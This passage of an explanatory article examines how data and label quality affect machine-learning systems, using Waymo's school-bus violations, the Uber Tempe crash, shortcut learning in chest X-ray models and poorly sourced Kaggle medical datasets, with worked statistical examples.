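Suppose the test images show 1,000 pedestrians and the labellers overlooked 100 distant ones. Detectors A and B both find the same 880 of the 900 labelled pedestrians, but A finds only 10 of the unlabelled ones, while B finds 90.

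| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians according to the test | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Pedestrians actually missed | 11% | 3% |
| Correct detections counted as false alarms | 10 | 90 |

The test favours detector A, which misses almost four times as many people.

The 2026 audit found something similar when it tested detectors on KITTI's old and new labels. RT-DETR, trained on the original labels, had an average precision of 78.5 on the old labels and 27.3 on the new ones. Grounding DINO rose from 29.2 to 39.4, overtaking RT-DETR on the new labels. Penquitt and colleagues conclude that rankings stay largely stable, which fits their results for everyday photographs but not for KITTI. The KITTI ranking reversed partly because the new labels include small objects and "don't care" regions, which RT-DETR had learned to ignore from the original labels.

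Misplaced boxes also affect test scores. Justo Miro and colleagues added random position errors, of the size they had measured, to Argoverse 2's test labels. One detector's average precision fell from 30.5 to 26.0, a drop almost twice its 2.3-point lead over the previous best method. The real errors are systematic, so they can instead raise scores. If the training and test boxes are both shifted forwards, a detector learns the shift and scores better on the test, but on the road it places every fast vehicle slightly too far ahead.

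Correcting test labels with the detector under test makes its score less trustworthy. If the team adds boxes only for the 10 unlabelled pedestrians that detector A found, the detector's 10 false alarms disappear and its measured miss rate stays at 2.2 percent, but it still misses 11 percent of all pedestrians in the test set. The people who label the test set have to search whole images without seeing any model's boxes.

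## Robotaxis and stopped school buses: situations that are rare in the data

Correct labels don't help with a situation that the data barely contain. In every US state, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus. In 2025 and 2026, driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, repeatedly drove past such buses in Atlanta and Austin. The official records point first to causes in parts of the system other than the training data.

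### The violations and the software fix

On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and along the left side past the stop arm. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, learned of the incident from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which gives this account. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

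Every school bus in Austin carries cameras that film passing cars. In a letter to Waymo on 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025), the city's school district counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* describes a November video in which a car stopped for a student and then accelerated while the student was still on the road. Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026) reports that the district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that when Waymo announced a recall on 5 December, it said its recent software changes were sufficient.

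Waymo had already deployed those changes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December, Waymo wrote that its engineers had identified the fault in October and that it had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It listed 12 citations related to the fault, the last on 14 November, and no collisions. The district complained that five violations had occurred after Waymo reported a fix in a letter of 5 November, but some of those cars may not yet have had the update.

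That cannot explain the later violations. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists three in December and one on 12 January 2026, which brought the district's total to 24.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency wants to know whether the software fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix. NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential in its filing, RQ26006, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Austin's early figures cannot account for most incidents coming after the fix, since 19 of the 24 violations there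 had happened by 20 November 2025. NHTSA must know of others, from later months, other cities or Waymo's own reports.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had received no citations since March. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, takes the second claim to mean citations involving school buses. Waymo and NHTSA could both be right, because an incident can occur without a citation and the later incidents may have happened before March. A recall query also does not establish that the fix failed.

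### What the records blame

According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's recall report, its cars have a feature that keeps them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts the intentions of other road users. After that, the system sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. The fix gives priority to remaining stopped. Waymo left the form's field for the cause blank, and the report does not mention training data.

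This explanation probably doesn't cover every incident. Phil Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety specialist, objects that many of the videos show cars that never visibly stopped or slowed (Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*). The Austin district's transport director told Ekbatani the same about some of the cars. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026). If the first happened in May, it came three months before the software release that Waymo blames.

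The incident of 12 January has another explanation. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. On a clear, dry morning, an empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction correctly stopped for the bus, the first vehicle to do so. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers passed the same bus. The board has not yet determined a probable cause.

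| Candidate cause | Evidence | What new data could change |
|---|---|---|
| The car decides that it is blocking the bus | Waymo's recall report | Little, because the fault lies in the priority between two rules |
| The car wrongly predicts what other road users will do | Waymo's recall report | Recordings of traffic around stopped buses could help if the prediction method is learned |
| A remote assistant gives a wrong answer | The incident of 12 January | Nothing in the car, unless better detection makes the question unnecessary |
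| The car fails to detect the signals | Videos of cars that did not slow down | Images of lights and stop arms could help if the signals are in view |

Waymo said that its car in Atlanta had approached the school bus from an angle at which the lights and stop sign were not visible, according to a Reuters report quoted by The Autopian. If that is right, more images of flashing lights would not have helped. The car would have had to treat any stopped school bus with caution.

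Neither Waymo's recall report nor the published NHTSA and NTSB documents attribute the behaviour to training data. That attribution is an inference, best supported by the prediction method, which could have made the wrong predictions if Waymo trained it on driving records with few stopped school buses. Koopman speculates that Waymo has moved towards end-to-end learning, in which one network turns sensor data directly into driving, and that such a network is hard to correct in rare cases. The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* instead suggests that Waymo picked up bad human habits by trying to drive more assertively. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) leaves all of these possibilities open, asking Waymo about remote assistance, every relevant design change since March 2020, and how the cars detect and classify stopped buses.

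### A missing requirement in Tempe

The first pedestrian death in a collision with a self-driving test car also resulted from a situation its developers had not provided for. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's 2019 investigation found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions with each change, so it could not predict that she was moving into the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

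The NTSB found that the probable cause was the inattention of the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, and listed Uber's poor safety-risk procedures among the contributing factors. It did not blame the training data. If Uber's engineers had added thousands of images of people crossing mid-block, the detector might have recognised Herzberg, but the path-prediction software would still not have allowed for a pedestrian crossing there. People can only write data requirements for situations that somebody has considered, and the rest of the system has to be able to act on what the model learns from the data.

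### What a half-day in a car park can add

In mid-December 2025, the Austin school district gathered buses and stop-arm signals in a school car park so that Waymo could record them, according to WIRED's *A School District Tried to Help Train Waymos to Stop* (March 2026). Ekbatani reports that the session involved two Waymo cars and seven buses from different manufacturers, and lasted four hours.

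In targeted collection, a team seeks out or stages a situation because ordinary driving supplies too few examples. The team knows when the bus's lights are on, so the labels are easy to get right. It can record the same bus from the same spot with the lights on and then off, so that the lights are almost the only difference the model can learn from. It can also include approaches to the bus that would be dangerous to wait for on the road.

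The data is less varied than the number of frames suggests. At ten images per second, two cars working for four hours produce 288,000 images per camera, but they all show the same seven buses. If one bus in 20 has an unusual light pattern, the probability that seven randomly chosen buses include none of that kind is 0.95⁷, or about 70 percent. Choosing buses from different manufacturers, as the district did, makes it more likely that the sample includes an unusual pattern if the patterns depend on the manufacturer.

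Recordings of a parked bus also show little about traffic. Waymo's explanation involves a car whose software classifies it as being in a bus's way, and the incident of 12 January involved a four-lane road on which other drivers kept going. Unless the team stages such traffic, a prediction method cannot learn from the recordings how people behave around a bus. If all the images with active signals show a car park and most of those without show a street, a model can learn to rely on the background instead of the signals. Recording the signals both on and off in the same place reduces that risk.

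WIRED's headline says the attempt "Didn't Work", and the transport director told Ekbatani that two or three more violations followed the session. This is weak evidence against the data, because the recordings may not yet have reached the software on the road. Waymo said in mid-January that it was still "reviewing these learnings".

### The cost of adding rare cases

Targeted collection makes a dataset more complete but less representative. Suppose that one in 2,000 scenes in ordinary driving shows a school bus with active signals. A million scenes then contain 500, and the team adds 4,500 staged ones. Such buses are now about ten times as common in the data as on the road, and the model learns the inflated frequency. Take a type of ambiguous scene, such as a yellow truck with flashing lights in the distance, that is actually an active school bus one time in ten. The odds of a bus are 1 to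 9 on the road but 10 to 9 in the enlarged data, so the model gives a probability of 53 percent. A car that stops at any probability above 50 percent will stop for all these scenes. Nine out of ten of those stops are unnecessary, and on a fast road an unnecessary stop can cause a collision.

The team can correct for this by giving each bus scene a weight of 0.1 in the loss. The 5,000 scenes then count as much as 500, but the model still learns from their greater variety. The team can separately set a low threshold for stopping, because driving past a stopped school bus is worse than stopping unnecessarily for a truck. The correct weight depends on how common such buses are in ordinary driving, which the team can estimate only from representative data.

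Targeted test data have a similar effect on the measured failure rate. In this invented example, engineers deliberately test a system on many approaches from side streets:

| Approach to the bus | Share of real encounters | Share of test | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| From behind | 60% | 20% | 0.1% |
| From the opposite direction | 38% | 30% | 0.5% |
| From a side street | 2% | 50% | 10% |

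The system fails in 5.2 percent of the test encounters, but weighting the three failure rates by each situation's share of real encounters gives 0.45 percent, which is the estimate of how often the system will fail on the road. The test is still useful because it reveals the 10 percent failure rate in encounters from a side street. A representative test of 500 encounters could easily miss those failures, since only about ten encounters would come from a side street.

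### How many encounters show that failures are rare

Suppose a car meets n stopped buses and stops correctly for all of them. As in the label check, the upper limit p on its failure rate, at 95 percent confidence, is the rate at which this result would have a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, a team needs about 30,000 encounters without a failure. Each failure adds to the number:

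| Failures observed | Upper limit on the failure rate | Encounters needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 105,000 |

According to Education Week, Waymo says its cars have thousands of school-bus encounters a week, so stopped school buses are not especially rare for the fleet as a whole, although particular variants may be. At an assumed 3,000 encounters a week, the fleet would need ten weeks to reach 30,000. Waymo identified its fault in October and began releasing the correction on 5 November, so it could hardly have collected that many real encounters with the new software before release. Any claim of such a low rate at that point would have had to rest on simulation or on replays of recorded encounters, which mostly repeat situations the engineers already know.

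The rule assumes that the encounters are independent and come from the intended conditions of use. A car that passes the same bus at the same stop on a hundred mornings has mostly tested one situation a hundred times. The rule also averages over all situations. If 2 percent of the 30,000 encounters, or 600, are approaches from a side street, the limit for such approaches is 1 in 200.

The system must also stay the same. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, but the August release introduced a fault that could not have appeared in those miles. Koopman points out that most of those miles were driven by different versions of the software. Strictly speaking, the count restarts at zero with every release, unless the developer can show that a change does not affect behaviour around buses.

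Finally, someone has to notice every failure, which matters for Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March. Allowing for the summer holidays, there were perhaps 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November, or 60,000 encounters at the assumed 3,000 a week. If every violation led to a citation, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 1 in 20,000. If only one in ten did, the limit would be 1 in 2,000. In Austin, a citation requires a camera on the bus, a reviewer who selects the video and a police officer who confirms the offence. Other cities may have no cameras on their buses.

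Comparisons with human drivers have the same difficulty. Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, told Fox 7 Austin that about 98 percent of people who received a ticket for passing a bus did not receive a second one. Waymo's cars received 24, but they share the same software and together drive far more than one person. Koopman divides the 24 violations by Waymo's roughly 200 local cars, which gives 12 percent, and estimates about 1 percent for cars with human drivers. A robotaxi probably spends far more of the day on the road than a private car, so this comparison exaggerates the difference per encounter. When it announced the recall, Waymo said it believed its updated cars were better than human drivers in these situations, which is also a claim about rates. NHTSA has asked Waymo how many times each vehicle has encountered a stopped school bus, which is the number needed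 to calculate the rate.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

A test cannot reveal failures in situations that it does not contain, but the data can indicate how often such situations will occur. The method is Good–Turing estimation, which the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited largely to Alan Turing. Suppose engineers sort 10,000 encounters into types by road layout, direction of approach, make of bus and position of the children. If 120 types occur exactly once, the estimated chance that the next encounter will be of a new type is

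120 / 10,000 = 1.2 percent.

To see why, we can pick one of the 10,000 encounters at random and treat it as the next one. Its type is missing from the other 9,999 only if that type occurred once, which is true of 120 encounters. If another 60 types occurred exactly twice, the estimate's margin of error is about 1.96 × √(120 + 2 × 60) / 10,000, or 0.3 percentage points.

At 3,000 encounters a week, 1.2 percent is 36 encounters of a new type. The car will probably handle many of them correctly, because they resemble earlier types. The estimate doesn't give the failure rate in new situations or indicate what those situations will be.

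The estimate depends on how finely the engineers divide the types, just as a coverage count depends on its bins. If they also record the colour of every parked car, nearly every encounter becomes unique and the estimate approaches 100 percent. They should therefore distinguish only the features that could change what the car ought to do, and choose them before counting. Unlike a completeness count over ODD parameters, the estimate doesn't require a list of all the combinations in advance.

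Good–Turing estimation also assumes that the next encounter comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones. Data from Austin are therefore a poor guide to the first week in a new city. The count must also exclude staged encounters. If engineers restage a type that occurred only once on the road and count the repeat, that type is no longer a single occurrence, and the estimate falls although the traffic has not changed.

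The records must contain the new situations and distinguish them from familiar ones. Uber's system alternately recorded Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, so it would not have registered a pedestrian crossing mid-block as a new type of situation. The most severe crashes may destroy the recorder and leave no recording.

School buses are only one of many unusual traffic situations. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November 2026 because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

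### Leaving the situation out of the ODD

A developer who lacks evidence for a rare situation can exclude it from the ODD. Koopman argues that Waymo should have done this early on with stopped school buses. The Austin school district demanded that Waymo halt operations at school times, which would have had much the same effect. On 24 November, an NHTSA official asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating at those times or planned to (Topka 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

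An exclusion that relies on the car to recognise an active bus fails whenever the car doesn't recognise one. Koopman therefore suggests that Waymo could avoid bus routes and scheduled stops at the relevant times, or treat every stopped school bus as if children were getting on or off. Both rules would still work if the car misread the bus's lights. Avoiding routes would reduce the number of encounters, so Waymo would collect less of the representative data it could later use to show that its cars stop reliably. It could keep collecting those data with safety drivers on board, which Koopman also recommends. The cars would still need a safe response to a bus that runs late or takes another road.

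## Chest X-rays: hidden subgroups and misleading correlations

A model trained on thousands of correctly labelled examples of a disease can still learn to rely on the wrong features. Three chest X-ray studies from 2018 to 2020 showed how this happens. In each, something other than the disease predicted the label in both the training and test data, so the models scored well.

### Collapsed lungs that doctors had already treated

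A lung can collapse when air gets between it and the chest wall, a condition called pneumothorax. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. Patients get the drain after diagnosis, so it can't help find undiagnosed patients.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model trained on ChestX-ray14, a public set of 112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A radiologist reviewed the model's errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no chest drain. The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains and found that 80 percent of the collapsed lungs had one.

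The study measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random image with the disease a higher score than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for those without. An untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless, so the model did worst on the patients who most needed it. (The figures don't quite fit together. Against the same negative images, the overall AUC would be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77, or 0.91, so the groups were probably not measured on the same images.)

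A model can score well on such data without using any information from the lungs. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) used 4,758 images from another public set, SIIM-ACR, half of them with a collapsed lung. A chest tube appears in 74 percent of the images with a collapsed lung and 11 percent of the others. A rule that flags every image with a tube would have an AUC of (0.74 + 0.89) / 2, or about 0.81.

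### How 88 percent can hide 60 percent

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 collapsed lungs, and the model's sensitivity (the share it finds) is 95 percent for those with a chest drain and 60 percent for those without.

| | Collapsed lungs | Found | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 800 | 760 | 40 | 95% |
| Without a drain | 200 | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 880 | 120 | 88% |

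If the labels don't record drains, the developer sees only the last row. But in an emergency department, where the model is supposed to find new cases, hardly anyone has a drain yet, so sensitivity will be close to 60 percent.

The average can also lead the developer to choose the worse model. A second model with sensitivities of 98 and 52 percent averages 88.8 percent, which is higher than the first model's average, but it misses 96 untreated patients instead of 80.

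Hidden subgroups also occur without a misleading correlation. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a model that found 98.1 percent of hip fractures overall but only 90.0 percent of the subtle ones. The test included just 38 subtle fractures, so the 90.0 percent figure has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2 percent of Mount Sinai's images, but only 1.2 percent of the NIH's and 1.0 percent of Indiana's. A model trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two sources and 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

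The first figure was misleading even for the two hospitals that supplied the training data. The model's AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's test images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. The combined figure was higher because a model can also raise it by ranking Mount Sinai's patients above the NIH's. Mount Sinai supplied 91 percent of the images with pneumonia but 20 percent of the others, so ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of about (0.91 + 0.80) / 2, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on the test images.

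A model can use this rule only if it can identify the hospital from the image. A network trained to do this correctly identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. It relied partly on the metal markers that technicians place in the picture to show left and right. Covering the markers would not have hidden the source, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify it with at least 95 percent confidence.

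To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the team built training sets with 10,000 patients from each of the two sources. They varied the rate at each source but kept the overall rate at 5 percent. The preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), gives these results:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
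|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The model scored higher on the internal test when the data was more misleading. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but when the rates were unequal, the gap between the two tests was too large to be due to chance.

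The hospitals' pneumonia rates probably differ partly because their images were labelled by different rules. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist's report mentioned it as a possibility, while the other two sources were stricter. Labels that are correct by each hospital's own rule could still mislead a model trained on the combined data.

### COVID-19 models that failed at new sites

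Early in the pandemic, X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce, and many research teams took positive images from one source and negative images from another. Every systematic difference between the two sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this approach. They took positive images from a collection of 408 X-rays, mostly copied from scientific papers and websites, and negative images from ChestX-ray14. For comparison, they built a second data set from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain, though its positive and negative images also came from different collections.

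DeGrave and colleagues trained models on each data set and tested them on both. They report that the AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 in one direction and from 0.995 to 0.70 in the other when models were tested on the data set they had not been trained on. The models lost about half of their advantage over guessing. Simpler models did no better. The gap remained when the team counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, so a difference in what the labels meant did not explain it.

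The team then edited the X-rays, in one case swapping the left–right markers between a positive and a negative image. The model's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to 50 percent, far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The estimate for the positive image stayed at about 99 percent, so the model did not rely on the marker alone.

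The team had reconstructed these models itself, but published models failed too. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) tested three of them on outside images and on data from a hospital trust, and their performance fell steeply. The harm was probably small, since DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent", although several hospitals had installed one of them for unclear purposes.

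### Newer models still rely on the drain

Li and colleagues tested eight foundation models, large networks that developers train on broad collections of images and then adapt to a task. Six were trained on medical images. The table shows results for five of these after adaptation, and for SegFormer, which the team trained from scratch. The last two columns cover only the quarter of cases with the smallest lung collapses.

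| Model | AUC, all images | Sensitivity, small collapse with a tube | Sensitivity, small collapse without a tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ark+ | 0.965 | 92% | 59% |
| MedImageInsights | 0.959 | 96% | 72% |
| CheXagent | 0.958 | 93% | 45% |
| RAD-DINO | 0.924 | 94% | 38% |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.879 | 86% | 47% |
| SegFormer | 0.887 | 91% | 46% |

When the team had the models outline the collapsed area, the outlines were no more accurate in images with a tube than in images without one. The collapse itself was therefore probably no easier to see in the images with a tube, which suggests that the models relied on the tube to classify them. Wrong labels are an unlikely explanation, because a radiologist had outlined every collapsed lung in this data set.

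Adapting MedImageInsights to the task raised its sensitivity for small untreated cases from 50 to 72 percent, but its overall AUC rose only from 0.958 to 0.959. Only 138 of the 2,379 collapsed lungs are small untreated cases, too few to affect the overall AUC much. They are also too few to rank the models reliably, since the interval for RAD-DINO's sensitivity runs from 32 to 72 percent.

Other recent work supports this. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested models that learn from images paired with text and found that all but one did better on images with drains. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (November 2026) reported that good average accuracy hid failures on particular findings.

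### Finding a subgroup that nobody labelled

One way to find hidden subgroups is to have a specialist list the clinically distinct forms of a disease and label only the test images for them. By the sample-size formula used for label checks, the team needs about 370 untreated collapsed lungs to measure a sensitivity near 60 percent to within 5 percentage points. If only one in five collapsed lungs is untreated, the team has to search through about 1,850 cases to find that many. The method also can't reveal a subgroup that the specialist didn't think of.

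Software can add the labels more cheaply. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a drain detector that found every drain in its test set, with an overall accuracy of 97.1 percent. Missed drains would be a more serious error than false alarms, because they make the model's performance on patients without drains look better than it is. If a detector missed 10 percent of the drains in the example above, 80 treated patients would be counted with the 200 untreated ones. The model finds 76 of those 80, so its apparent sensitivity for patients without a drain would be (120 + 76) / 280, or 70 percent instead of 60. The developers sensibly set their detector's threshold low so that it would miss few drains.

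An error audit starts from the model's mistakes instead of a list. A specialist looks through the missed cases and false alarms for something they have in common, which is how the radiologist noticed the missing drains. This takes less work, but the specialist may overlook a subgroup with only a few cases.

Developers can partly automate the search by looking for clusters of errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this in four steps:

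1. They took all test images with the same label and recorded the model's internal values for each, just before its final output.
2. They divided the images into two, three, four and five clusters with similar values.
3. For each division, they picked the two clusters with the largest difference in error rate, ignoring clusters of 100 images or fewer.
4. From these pairs, they kept the one whose centres were furthest apart, so that a specialist could compare the images.

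For collapsed lungs, 17 percent of the images in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84 percent in the low-error cluster. On a set of bone X-rays, the method hardly separated the known subgroups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes the general difficulty that training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant differences between images. If a scanner setting causes errors but leaves little trace in the model's internal values, clustering will not find it.

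### Testing whether the images reveal their source

A team can check for the fault in the pneumonia data by training a separate model to predict the hospital from the image, then calculating how well the hospital alone predicts the disease. The data are dangerous if both predictions are accurate. Recognising the hospital does little harm if the disease is equally common at every hospital, as in the first row of the pneumonia experiment.

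The team should repeat the test for scanners and wards. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with inverted colours. Zech and colleagues only noticed this when they reviewed the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so even a model for a single hospital could have learned to predict it by recognising the scanner.

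### Splitting by patient and by site

Leakage occurs when test data are not independent of the training data. ChestX-ray14 has an average of 3.6 images per patient. If a developer randomly assigns 70 percent of the images to training, and one of a patient's four images is in the test set, the probability that at least one of the other three is in the training set is 1 − 0.3³, or 97 percent. The model can then use the patient's ribs or drain to match the test image to a training image and output the same label. Assigning all of a patient's images to the same set prevents this.

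But splitting by patient did not reveal the faults in the pneumonia and COVID-19 data. Both teams had split their main data sets that way, and the models still scored 0.93 and 0.99 because the test patients came from the same sources as the training patients. To separate the sources as well, a developer can train on all hospitals but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each hospital. A test at a hospital that supplied no data during development is stronger still, because nobody can have tuned the model to that hospital's data.

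External testing only reveals misleading correlations that differ between hospitals. Drains are a standard treatment for collapsed lungs, so a model that relies on seeing a drain can do well at a new hospital too. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports a similar gap on CheXpert, another public data set, with an AUC of 0.85 for images with drains and 0.77 for those without. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a model could recognise a patient's sex at any hospital and use it to predict COVID-19 if men and women had different infection rates. An external test therefore needs to report results for each subgroup as well as an average.

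### What the METRIC framework would have caught

In *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine*, Schwabe, Becker and colleagues (2024) reviewed 120 papers on data quality and combined 461 terms into 15 dimensions. Developers are meant to assess these dimensions for a particular medical use.

| Cluster | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Measurement process | Device error, human-induced error, completeness, source credibility |
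| Timeliness | Timeliness |
| Representativeness | Variety, depth of data, target class balance |
| Informativeness | Understandability, redundancy, informative missingness, feature importance |
| Consistency | Rule-based consistency, logical consistency, distribution consistency |

In METRIC, coverage is a more useful check for these failures than completeness, which only means that few values are missing. Coverage, a part of depth of data, measures whether each relevant subset is itself varied and has a suitable balance of classes. Homogeneity, a part of distribution consistency, measures whether "data from different hospitals [can] be identified by statistics".

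| Failure | Most relevant METRIC check | Would it have caught the failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Most collapsed lungs already had a drain | Coverage | Only if someone thought of treatment as relevant and labelled the drains |
| Pneumonia was far more common at one hospital | Coverage and homogeneity | Yes, from a table of pneumonia rates by hospital |
| Positive and negative COVID-19 images came from different sources | Coverage | Yes, because each source supplied only one class |
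| One patient's images are in both the training and the test set | Uniqueness | No, because it looks for duplicate records |

METRIC also calls for a variety of data sources, but variety alone could have made matters worse. Adding a second hospital to the pneumonia data made them more varied, but it also made recognising the hospital useful for prediction. DeGrave and Janizek's advice in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* avoids this problem by having every participating hospital supply both positive and negative cases.

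The framework has no dimension for independence between training and test data, because it assesses one fixed data set at a time. It also began as a list of things to consider, without measures or pass marks. *Metric Hub* (2026) has since added a library of measures and decision trees for choosing among them.

### Whether checks on the data can be enough

One objection to all such checks is that these faults appear only after someone has trained a model, as happened with the drains. Models trained on the same data can also behave differently. In Li and colleagues' experiment, sensitivity for small untreated cases ranged from 38 to 72 percent across models adapted on the same images, although part of that spread is due to chance.

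No check on the data alone can show that a model will use the right features, but such a check can show that a data set is unfit. If all the positive images come from one source and all the negative ones from another, no test on those data can distinguish a model that detects the disease from one that detects the source. A table of labels by source is enough to reject such a data set before training. The pneumonia rates in such a table would at least have required an explanation.

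Some checks need a trained model other than the one under assessment, such as a hospital classifier. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes others, which test whether a single property, such as sharpness or contrast, separates positive from negative images. These tests detected both shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular COVID-19 data set compiled by computer scientists, and neither in three data sets curated by medical professionals. A developer can run them before building the diagnostic model, but each test detects only the shortcut it was designed to find.

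Discovering the misleading drain pattern took a trained model and a radiologist. Now that developers know about it, they can write a requirement for the next data set, for example that the test set include at least 370 untreated collapsed lungs and that sensitivity be reported separately for them. They still need to audit the finished model's errors, because the next misleading pattern may be one that nobody has thought to label.

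## Stroke and diabetes data on Kaggle: models built on data of unknown origin

Researchers could trace the faults in the chest X-ray data because they knew which hospital supplied each image. For two popular data sets on stroke and diabetes, no public record shows which hospital supplied the rows, or whether any hospital did. Both are on Kaggle, a website where anyone can share data. Google bought Kaggle in 2017, and the site had 28.5 million registered users by the end of 2025, according to *From PhysioNet to foundation models*.

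Gibson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, found 125 peer-reviewed studies of clinical prediction models built from the two datasets. These models estimate a patient's chance of having or developing a disease. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* gives further counts from the same work.

| Where the models went | Number |
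|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed studies, from 32 countries | 125 |
| Review articles that cite the models | 86 |
| Models built into computer or phone tools, besides those in the next row | 11 |
| Models with evidence of clinical use | 3 |
| Models cited in a medical device patent | 1 |
| Policy documents that cite the studies | 0 |

Two of the 11 tools, both stroke-risk calculators, were still online when the study came out. Recommendations for practice appeared in 67 percent of the stroke articles and 80 percent of the diabetes articles.

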